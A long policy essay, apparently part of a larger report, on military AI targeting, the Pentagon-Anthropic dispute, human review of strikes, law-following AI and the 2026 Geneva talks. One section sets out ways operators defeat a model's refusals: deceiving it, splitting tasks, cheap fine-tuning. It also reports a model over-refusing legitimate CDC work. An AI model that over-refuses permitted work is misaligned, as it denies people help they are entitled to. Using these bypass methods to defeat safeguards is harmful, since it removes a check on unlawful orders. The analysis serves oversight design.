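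American policy rarely requires a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Directive 3000.09 does not require one. The contract's clause on other high-stakes decisions is similarly limited to decisions that already need a person's approval. An officer could satisfy it by clicking "approve" without reading.

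OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models. They run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls, and its own security-cleared staff work alongside the government. This gives OpenAI a chance to detect some breaches itself. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that loses its connection, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected.

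| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
| Company's view of how the military uses the model | None | Partial, through its own safety software |
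| Strikes that AI recommends and a person approves | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

### Where the litigation and the contracts stand

Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei wrote to him that "we are very close here". That message is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. But Lin said the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI suppliers.

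On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may have a reason to exclude suppliers that build refusals into their models.

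On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

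The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished preparing to move its classified work to other models. By then it had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to a general AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's refusal therefore disrupted the Pentagon's work for some months and cost Anthropic, by its own estimate, billions of dollars. It is hard to see such a refusal as a strong deterrent to the customer.

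Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of the red lines as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The Pentagon responds that it asked only for lawful uses. Both could be right, because American law has few rules on autonomous weapons.

### The strikes that the red lines leave alone

US missiles destroyed the school in Minab the day after Hegseth's announcement, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting software. Neither red line applied to that strike, because people had approved the target. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have affected Lavender in Gaza either.

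Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that the red line protects human control, meaning that a person can intervene in time, but not human judgment, meaning that a person weighs the circumstances and decides whether the attack is lawful. A decision-support system filters the data, selects the features that its algorithm treats as relevant and presents a finished target. The officer who approves the target never gains the knowledge of the scene that a legal judgment needs, particularly in ambiguous cases such as a civilian who may be taking part in the fighting. Villar thinks the approval mainly makes the system look legitimate to the public. Her objection does not apply to software that only displays information and leaves people to work out who is a lawful target.

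Villar is right about what the red line omits, but probably puts too much blame on the automatic production of targets. In Gaza, the demand for targets and the lenient rules would have weakened officers' judgment even if the software had only displayed information.

The ban on autonomous weapons also keeps in place human reviewers who might refuse to approve a target or might later talk about it, a benefit missing from Villar's argument. Much of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from the officers who approved its targets.

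A supplier that accepted Villar's point might instead forbid the use of its model to nominate people as targets, or require the operator to show reviewers the underlying evidence and give them a minimum time to study it. Such terms would address the actual problem more directly but would be harder to enforce, because a supplier that can't see the prompts also can't see whether an officer has opened the footage.

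### Whether a company should overrule a government

The main objection to suppliers' limits is that they are undemocratic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says in a statement that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, but they have no vote on Anthropic's board, and the company's executives also answer to investors.

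This objection is strongest against a supplier that is hard to replace or that wants a say over individual operations. The Pentagon alleged that Anthropic had asked for this. It cited a meeting in December 2025 at which, by its account, Anthropic's leaders said officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a general would have good reason to dislike having to call a company in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond the two usage limits, and Amodei's statement accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

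A fixed limit, announced in advance to a customer with other suppliers, is closer to an ordinary refusal to sell than to a veto. The Pentagon's move to other models shows that such a limit doesn't stop the government from doing anything. But the more effective a limit is, the more it resembles a veto. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same limits, they would have bound the government, but Thayer's objection would also have been much stronger.

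Some supporters of the red lines share part of the concern. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic's stand but argued that people's safety and rights should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should make the limits law. A company can change its policy under commercial pressure, and Anthropic had already agreed to remove most of its restrictions.

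### Weapons that refuse unlawful fire

Unlike a contract, a refusal built into the machine would restrain the operator even if nobody enforced it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this idea in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of research for the US Army. The book describes an "ethical governor", a component that sits between the software that decides to shoot and the weapon.

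The governor first blocks any proposed attack that breaches prohibitions taken from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. It then checks that the robot's orders call for the attack. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected civilian harm acceptable given the target's military importance. If it finds none, it withholds fire. In one simulation, based on an incident in Afghanistan, it blocked an attack on a group of fighters because they were standing in a cemetery.

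Arkin argues that robots might behave better than soldiers, without claiming they would be perfect. He bases this partly on soldiers' attitudes in the MHAT-IV survey. A robot has no fear or anger. It also has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is sure before firing. It could record and report crimes by the soldiers around it. An operator could override a robot's refusal, but would first have to accept responsibility explicitly, and the system would keep a record.

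The requirement to accept responsibility resembles what Lerner and Tetlock recommend, since people would know before acting that they might have to explain themselves. But it is useful only if someone outside the chain of command reads the record. The operator also supplies the governor's rules and data. A governor applying the Israeli army's limit of 20 civilians for a junior fighter would have opened fire on a house full of people. At Minab, a governor using the American database would have identified the site as a naval facility and had no grounds for refusing to fire.

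### Moving human judgment to the design stage

Two other writers doubt that a person at the point of approval adds much, and would rather see people exercise judgment earlier. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, gives three reasons for doubt:

- Some systems work better without a person. Examples are ship defences that must react at superhuman speed, and swarms of drones that share too much information for anyone to follow.
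- Control may be an illusion even when the reviewer has enough time. Developers test a system together with its operators and adjust the display until the operators reach the "right" answer more often.
- There may be no moral difference between choosing one target from certain data and defining a whole class of targets with equally good data. What matters is which method works better.

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher, illustrates the point about displays with an invented case. Testers distrust a target recognition program whenever something that looks like a school bus, but isn't one, appears beside the target. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers start to rely on the program. Their doubts were mistaken, so the change makes the system more accurate. But an operator who regards most refusals as mistakes could use the same process to remove details that prompt justified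 refusals. Nobody would have to order reviewers to approve, because the screen would no longer show them a reason to refuse.

Davidovic's argument is mainly about safety, where the test is whether the combined system makes fewer errors. That test works only if the operator and everyone else agree on what an error is. If they don't, a slower and less accurate arrangement may be worth keeping because it gives somebody the chance to refuse. Davidovic doesn't conclude that armies should trust the machines, and suggests there may be cases, such as robots that kill by facial recognition, where they should not use AI at all.

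In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management scholar Michael Santoro argues that human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must judge it by its route, timing and behaviour. Santoro says that if such clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. He adds that a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better than the model in a situation too unusual for it.

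Someone still has to decide how to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing innocent people. Let x be the probability that the van carries attackers, M the cost of letting attackers through and K the cost of destroying an innocent van. Striking has the lower expected cost when

x × M > (1 − x) × K, or x > K / (K + M).

If killing the innocent is nine times as bad as missing the attackers, the model should recommend a strike only when the probability that the targets are attackers is above 90 percent. The threshold falls to 50 percent if the two are equally bad. Santoro wants military leaders to choose this balance in advance, in line with doctrine and law, rather than leave it to whoever is on duty. People would monitor the system for drift or failure. Engineers, buyers and commanders would each answer for their own mistakes, negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

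This is persuasive when the operator wants to protect civilians, but otherwise it gives the most important decision to the least trustworthy people. Israel's military leaders also fixed the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance. Still, a court or an inspector can read a written threshold, which gives it one advantage over thousands of separate judgments. A commander who had set K at a tenth of M would struggle to claim later that the deaths were unforeseen.

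### AI that obeys the law before its user

Arkin's governor needed programmers to translate each rule into code, but language models can read laws as written. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues build on this ability in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They focus on AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. An agent that always obeyed its user would commit any crime the user wanted, and they call such an agent an AI henchman. They propose that in high-stakes settings, especially government, developers should design agents to be loyal only within the law and to refuse illegal instructions.

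O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which would have to comply with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They compare this with the way the law came to treat corporations as persons.

The proposal avoids much of Thayer's objection because legislatures, rather than a company, would set the limits. A law-following Claude would in principle have met the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". Who decides whether a use is lawful would remain in dispute. Operators usually make that judgment themselves, and if a model refused an order its operator considered legal, the refusal would contradict the operator's lawyers.

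The law can also permit a great deal of harm. Amodei's complaint about domestic surveillance was partly that some of it is legal, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant. Many terrible strikes in war are not crimes. A model that refused only crimes would have had no reason to refuse the Minab strike, unless its developers also required it to verify targets.

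### How many people an abuse of power needs

O'Keefe and colleagues single out government partly because the law has always relied on officials and soldiers to refuse illegal orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people whose cooperation a coup used to need. Matrice Jacobine, who posted Amodei's statement on a discussion forum, similarly commented there that autonomous weapons would let authoritarians run a military dictatorship with very few staff.

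Evidence from My Lai and Milgram's laboratory suggests that any one person will probably comply, but a large group may still include someone who refuses. Suppose an unlawful order needs 40 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If software that always complies does the work of 38 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. If the software instead has a 60 percent chance of refusing, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95² × 0.4, or about 64 percent.

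This calculation overstates how well people act as a check, because a single refusal often stops nothing and soldiers are influenced by what other soldiers do. It may also overstate how well the software does. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so wording that gets past one copy will probably get past all of them.

Anthropic tries to reproduce these refusals in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those others with AI could remove a check. The company asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

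Two features of Anthropic's constitution limit what it can achieve. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it may not apply to the versions that armies use. Under the constitution, Claude also should not resist legitimate human oversight through deception or sabotage. Claude may decline to take part, but it is not supposed to stop anyone from retraining it or doing the work some other way.

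### How operators can get around a refusal

Models will misjudge some orders, and mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are unlawful, and that a model refuses 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the lawful ones. It refuses 9 unlawful orders and about 50 lawful ones, so more than four in five of its refusals are wrong. Soldiers would soon demand an override, and once they were used to overriding the model, they would probably override the 9 correct refusals too.

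Armies have innocent reasons to want models that rarely refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That wording covers refusals that would protect somebody as well as useless ones.

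An operator can also deceive a model more easily than it can deceive a person at the scene. The operator can describe a school as a naval base, or split the work so that one copy of the model labels images and another converts coordinates. Kelman and Hamilton found that dividing a task helps people ignore its purpose. A model that receives only one fragment may have no way to discover that purpose.

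If deception fails, the operator can replace the model or retrain it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports removing most of the safeguards of a leading model of the time with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers can restrict who may retrain their models, but anyone can modify an open-weight model, whose files are public. Köbis and colleagues' experiment suggests that models may comply more often than people even without retraining.

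Replacing a model still takes time and skilled people. The government gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Some engineers told to retrain a model to accept unlawful orders may refuse, or keep copies of their instructions. Those instructions could be valuable evidence, because a commander who had ordered a model's refusal trained away could not easily claim ignorance. These obstacles might delay a government acting on impulse, but they would not prevent a determined one from getting a compliant system.

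One objection is that a machine that refuses an order can't be held accountable, because nobody can question or punish it. If a missile defence system declined to fire and a city burned, the developers who could answer for it might have left the company years before. This problem is serious when only the machine can act in time. It is less serious in most approvals, because a refusal returns the decision to a person, who can order the strike by other means and answer for it. The objection seems right when a machine goes further and acts to stop its users, because it is then exercising power over them.

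### Microsoft's opposite priority

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027.

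The draft addresses the danger of a machine that pursues a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. Human control is a good remedy for that danger, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a different one. In a targeting room, the humans in control are the operator's own staff, and a model that puts their control first does not protect the people on the target list.

The two approaches conflict less than their priorities suggest. A model that declines an unlawful order, explains why and lets its users switch it off has refused without escaping human control, and Anthropic's constitution sets roughly this standard. The main conflict arises when users tell the model to continue. Ranking human control first then favours obedience, unless the rules the model must not work around include the law.

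## Oversight that does not depend on trusting the operator

An operator can replace a supplier that sets limits and retrain a model that refuses, so neither gives lasting protection from an operator intent on harm. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, would design human oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong motives, an approach Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that, paradoxically, people can reasonably trust democratic institutions because elections, independent courts and the separation of powers are all designed for officials who may abuse their positions.

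Some overseers, such as reviewers, can change a decision before it takes effect. Others, such as auditors and appeal boards, check it afterwards. Laux proposes six principles, two of which (rotation and limited powers) apply only to people who check afterwards:

- Justification: a public body explains why it uses an AI system and shows that its overseers can do their job.
- Periodic mandates: auditors rotate, so they depend less on pleasing one client.
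- Collective decisions: several people decide together, because any one of them may be corrupt.
- Limited powers: no auditing body has a monopoly, so auditors can check one another.
- Accountability in law: people harmed by a decision can appeal or sue.
- Transparency: the public can find out how the oversight works and whether the human involvement is real.

Laux is more confident that these principles will correct bad incentives than that they will make people competent. Rotation, for instance, may remove auditors just as they have learned the job. The AI Act requires two people to confirm some face matches, but Laux thinks two are too few to gain much from pooling their judgments and would add a third.

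The principles suit European public bodies, which Laux mainly had in mind, because people harmed by these bodies can usually go to a court that the government does not control. A family under bombardment usually can't, so each safeguard needs to be judged more strictly, by how well it would work if the operator tried to defeat it.

### Proof before use

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show experimental evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before the agency could start using the algorithm. Under this rule, Poland's labour ministry could not have relied on its clerks as a safeguard without showing that they caught bad profiles.

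An agency can design an experiment to get the result it wants. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most simple slips but missed most errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules, so a test made up of swapped digits would make almost any reviewer look good. The agency could also test rested volunteers and then introduce a quota the following month. Someone other than the agency should therefore choose the errors and repeat the test once the system is in use.

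Public approval is a weaker protection. It may work for a welfare system, because claimants can vote and complain, but the people at risk from targeting software are usually foreigners. Nobody in Gaza had a vote on Lavender, and many Israeli voters might have approved it after 7 October.

### Giving reviewers room to refuse

Reviewers have a reason to approve recommendations if their commander decides whether they are promoted. Moving them out of the chain of command, so that someone else appoints, pays and promotes them, should raise R, the chance that they refuse a recommendation they know is bad. The operator could respond by lobbying for loyal appointees, or by withholding evidence so that reviewers have no grounds for refusing. Fixed terms and a right to see everything the targeting staff see would make this harder. But outsiders may know less about the operation than the commander's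 own staff, which could lower N, the chance that they notice a problem.

Reviewers also need protection when they refuse, and their refusals have to affect the decision. Suppose each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of refusing a bad target, and the operator can pass a refused target to someone else. If the operator tries up to five reviewers, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. A better rule would let a refusal stand unless a named commander overrules it in writing. This would raise H, the chance that the organisation heeds the refusal, and probably R too, since people are more willing to object when it makes a difference. A hostile operator could still retaliate less visibly, for example with a dull posting or a missed promotion. An outside body could compare the careers of reviewers who refuse with those of reviewers who don't, but there may be too few refusals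 to prove anything.

Polish clerks had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the computer. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would remove that incentive to agree, and it could raise N because it is difficult to explain a file without reading it. Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests that much depends on whether the person reading the reasons wants accuracy or more approvals. Reviewers can also evade the rule by pasting in a stock paragraph or having a language model write a different, plausible one for every case. Evasion would be harder if each approval had to cite evidence that did not come from the system making the recommendation.

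A minimum review time also mainly affects N. At ten minutes a name instead of 20 seconds, Lavender's list would take one officer about 770 working days instead of 26, so the army would need 30 times as many officers or a much shorter list. A minimum time can't make anyone read the files, and reviewers could open several at once and wait. But in the checking model used for Gaza, it largely removes the penalty for delay, s, because a reviewer who spends the ten minutes checking is no slower than one who doesn't check.

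### Making someone answer for the harm

The remaining measures work mostly through q, the chance that someone punishes a wrongful approval. Investigators need records that the operator cannot quietly rewrite. A common method is to give each log entry a fingerprint, a short code that a mathematical function, called a hash, computes from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1).

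Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint. If the operator has to send the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day, that body can detect later tampering without seeing the secret entries.

This method cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it. An operator could also decide difficult cases by telephone without logging them, or log only the reviewer's click. A useful log would include what the screen displayed and which files the reviewer opened, so that a court could tell a reviewer who never had the evidence from one who ignored it. Operators would also need to keep the log for many years. The AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months, but Australian police arrested Oliver Schulz 11 years after the killing for which he faces trial.

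An investigator from outside the unit is of limited use if the operator controls the findings. After the Minab strike, an officer from outside Central Command led the investigation, but Central Command then kept the report. A stronger rule would start an inquiry automatically after any credible report of civilian deaths, let the investigator compel evidence, and fix a publication date in law. A hostile government could still understaff the inquiry or close it early, as happened with Britain's Operation Northmoor, though the motive there is disputed.

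Regularly published statistics would let outsiders examine an operator's review process before a scandal. An army or insurer could publish how many recommendations its reviewers received, how many they refused, how many refusals superiors overruled, and the median review time. These figures would not identify any target or patient. A refusal rate near zero combined with a median review time of 1.2 seconds would be hard to explain, though the refusal rate alone would not prove that reviewers were careless. However, the operator could classify the figures or hide its important decisions among thousands of trivial ones.

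Crootof, the law professor who blamed the Pentagon's targeting process for Minab, has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. Victims would not have to prove that an officer had a guilty mind. States would therefore have to pay for honest mistakes that criminal law excuses, and for deaths that a reviewer who applied lenient rules perfectly would still allow.

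A rich state could treat the payments as a fee for killing people. The payments would also give the state a new reason not to count the dead, so someone else would have to count them. A payment from the national treasury makes little difference to a commander. Charging it to the command's own budget might matter more, because generals notice when they have less money for other things.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

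Most of these measures don't show whether reviewers stop bad recommendations. The simplest test is to mix some known bad ones into the queue and see whether reviewers reject them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images. The test must run where approval harms no one. An insurer can intercept a test denial before it reaches a patient. An army should use old or invented cases in a training shift, since a fake target in a live queue could lead to an actual strike.

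Suppose the test includes 60 bad recommendations and reviewers refuse none of them. If their true catch rate is c, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − c)⁶⁰. With a catch rate of 5 percent, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. A true rate of 5 percent or more would therefore rarely produce such a bad result, and statisticians would say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 5 percent. Larger tests give tighter limits:

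| Bad recommendations, none caught | Upper limit on the true catch rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The test also needs sound recommendations, or a reviewer who refused everything would get full marks.

A low score doesn't show whether reviewers missed the errors or saw them and approved anyway. To separate the two, the screen could ask for a private assessment, such as how likely the target is to be lawful, and lock the answer before the "approve" button becomes active. As an invented example, suppose two units each refuse 3 of 60 bad targets:

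| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Privately marked as bad | 24 | 3 |
| Refused | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated N | 40% | 5% |
| Estimated R | 12.5% | 100% |

Unit B needs training or better information, but more training would do little for Unit A, whose reviewers need protection from whoever is making them say yes. The estimates of R are rough because they rest on few cases. For Unit A, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 32 percent.

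Reviewers will answer honestly only if their commander can't see their answers, so the answers should go straight to an outside body. In live work, these private assessments would also give criminal courts evidence they usually lack. An officer who wrote "probably civilian" and then approved the strike would struggle to claim an honest mistake. Some officers would refuse more often as a result, while others would learn to write "probably lawful" every time. Keeping test answers out of disciplinary files might therefore produce better information, and it would sacrifice little justice because nobody is hurt in a test.

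An operator can easily cheat on such a test. It could warn reviewers, use only obvious errors, or run the test when nobody is demanding targets. It could also mark the answers by its own rules. Under Israel's limit of 20 civilians for a junior fighter, an officer who approved a strike expected to kill 15 could be marked correct. An outside examiner has to choose both the cases and the standard, and keep the usual quota in place during the test.

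### The accountability surface

These measures all concentrate on the approval step, but much of the failure at Minab happened years earlier, in a database. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024), a brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, offers a way to examine the whole chain of decisions. A military's accountability surface is the extent to which people involved in using force will in practice answer for undue harm. The term is adapted from cybersecurity, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get at it.

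Each new tool should be assessed for whether it would enlarge or shrink that surface. Holland Michel expects automation to shrink it. Some machine errors are practically impossible for a user to detect, so it would be unreasonable to blame the user. The engineers didn't know about the error either, or they would have fixed it. A faulty detection can then lead an analyst to overrate a target and a planner to assign a bomb to it, and each can blame the step before. A tool can therefore make mistakes rarer while making it less likely that anyone is held accountable for those that remain.

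Holland Michel proposes that armies list in advance every way the tool might fail and every way a person might fail while using it, and then ask of each one, "With whom would the buck stop?" For Minab, the list would have had to include the failure of an analyst's note to reach the main database. If nobody could say who would answer for that, the army would have discovered the gap in accountability before it struck a school.

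An army can complete the exercise without meaning its answers. It could write "the commander" in every row, since armies already say that commanders are responsible for everything. A more demanding version would also require the army to say when anyone in that post last faced consequences for that kind of failure. For many rows, the honest answer would probably be never. Holland Michel makes the related point that armies already hold people to account badly, so rules for AI should try to raise the standard, not just preserve it.

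### What American and European rules would change

According to Spatola, keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI, from the White House's National Policy Framework to state bills. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring competent overseers and logs. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act makes the system's developer responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, and so does too little about causes in the design and the workplace. Workplace causes include overseers' quotas, which the developer does not set.

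Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026) report in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that US senators have also been trying to regulate how the Pentagon develops and uses AI. They warned in July that important gaps in the protection of civilians remain. None of the proposals seems to have become law by early December. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would give legal force to the Pentagon's existing phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would be a gain, because a defence secretary could no longer delete the phrase by memo. But the phrase doesn't protect a reviewer who refuses approval, require reasons for an approval, or let anyone outside the department test whether the judgment is good.

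A legal requirement may also achieve less than it seems to. Federal law already required the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian harm, and that policy stayed in force while most of the staff responsible for carrying it out left. Congress has more control over funding. It could, for example, release funds for a targeting program only after cleared staff had seen the results of a seeded test.

### What states agreed in Geneva

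The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report with possible elements of an agreement.

The report may not cover an approval screen. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the report's description of a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The test is what a system can do, so a drone that can attack by itself would count even if its crew approved every target. Software that recommends a house to an officer, who then sends a piloted aircraft, may not count because it cannot engage a target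 by itself.

The boundary is uncertain, however. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The final report requires only that they operate together. Sari thinks this looser wording, combined with the focus on what a system can do, might cover sensors and analytical software merely because they could feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. Sari adds that it is unclear whether states intended this.

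The text on human judgment became weaker as the talks went on. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July draft required human judgment and control and set out specific measures to implement them. The ICRC urged states to keep that detail. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it. The school in Minab, which had once belonged to a naval base, shows how much harm can follow from such a change of use.

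The United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a fuller summary in Ukrainian, describes about 15 hours of changes in a closed session. The two delegations brought about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The changes also removed a reference to ethics and requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably.

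The deleted clause on reviewing targets would have come closest to putting a human in the loop. Its loss matters because a human reviewer can at least refuse or later talk to a journalist. But unless other clauses had defined the review, an officer could have claimed to comply after spending 20 seconds checking that a target was male.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considers the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations and notes that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with the law. Governments disagree about what that commits them to. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey stated that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. Constant control would be impractical for a missile defence system.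 But if the references add nothing to existing law, they do not protect a reviewer whom that law leaves unprotected.

Sceptical states also criticised the drafting. In the previous day's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledges that some delegations objected to terms with no agreed meaning in the laws of war. Switzerland called the text at that stage a minimum basis and warned against diluting it further, but it was diluted the next day.

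The drafts contained little about who would be held accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a sentence in the March draft saying that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Any army can accept that sentence, because it doesn't specify which human will be responsible or who will hold that person to account. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises a related criticism by the researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz that the proposals leave a gap in enforcement when a weapon operates with no link to a human.

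### Why the talks did not lead to a treaty

The member states met again from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal shrank.

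Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in dispute. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which few people seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Around two on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three.

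The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content and legal status are undecided, and either Russia or the United States can veto any later move to make it binding. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind.

Løvold concludes that states serious about limits will have to pursue them outside the convention. States did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated separately after the convention failed to produce a ban. The United States and Russia did not join that treaty, and they would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could still bind many armies, and its members could require the logs, tests and outside investigations that cannot pass in Geneva, where decisions need consensus.

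### Delay, secrecy and who oversees the overseers

A ten-minute minimum for review is reasonable when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but the delay could get soldiers under fire killed. The usual solution is an exception for emergencies, but a hostile operator would soon label every case urgent. Someone could review every urgent approval afterwards and publish the share of cases that the operator had labelled urgent. Outside war, much of the delay is avoidable. An insurer can pay at once when the software recommends payment and reserve the slow review for denials, since only a denial can leave a patient without care.

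An army can have a good reason for secrecy even if it also has something to hide. If an enemy learned that officers needed special permission to risk more than ten civilians, it could keep eleven beside every commander. That risk is a reason to show casualty limits and target files only to inspectors with security clearance, but a poor reason to hide how often reviewers refuse permission or how they did in last year's test. Holland Michel warns that when governments shield accountability from public view, "the organs of justice will atrophy". Inspectors could easily become ineffective too if they see everything but aren't allowed to disclose any of it.

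The inspectors may also be lazy, frightened or loyal to the wrong people, and anyone appointed to inspect them could have the same faults. Laux proposes having several bodies with comparable technical skill check one another. For an army, these might include a legislative committee, a court and an inspector general, each appointed by a different authority. If one passed a unit that another had failed, the disagreement would be a warning.

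That arrangement is weakest when one leader can dismiss or intimidate all of them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The Pentagon inspector general's office kept working and still criticised the department over civilian harm in May 2026, but it could not make the department accept its recommendation.

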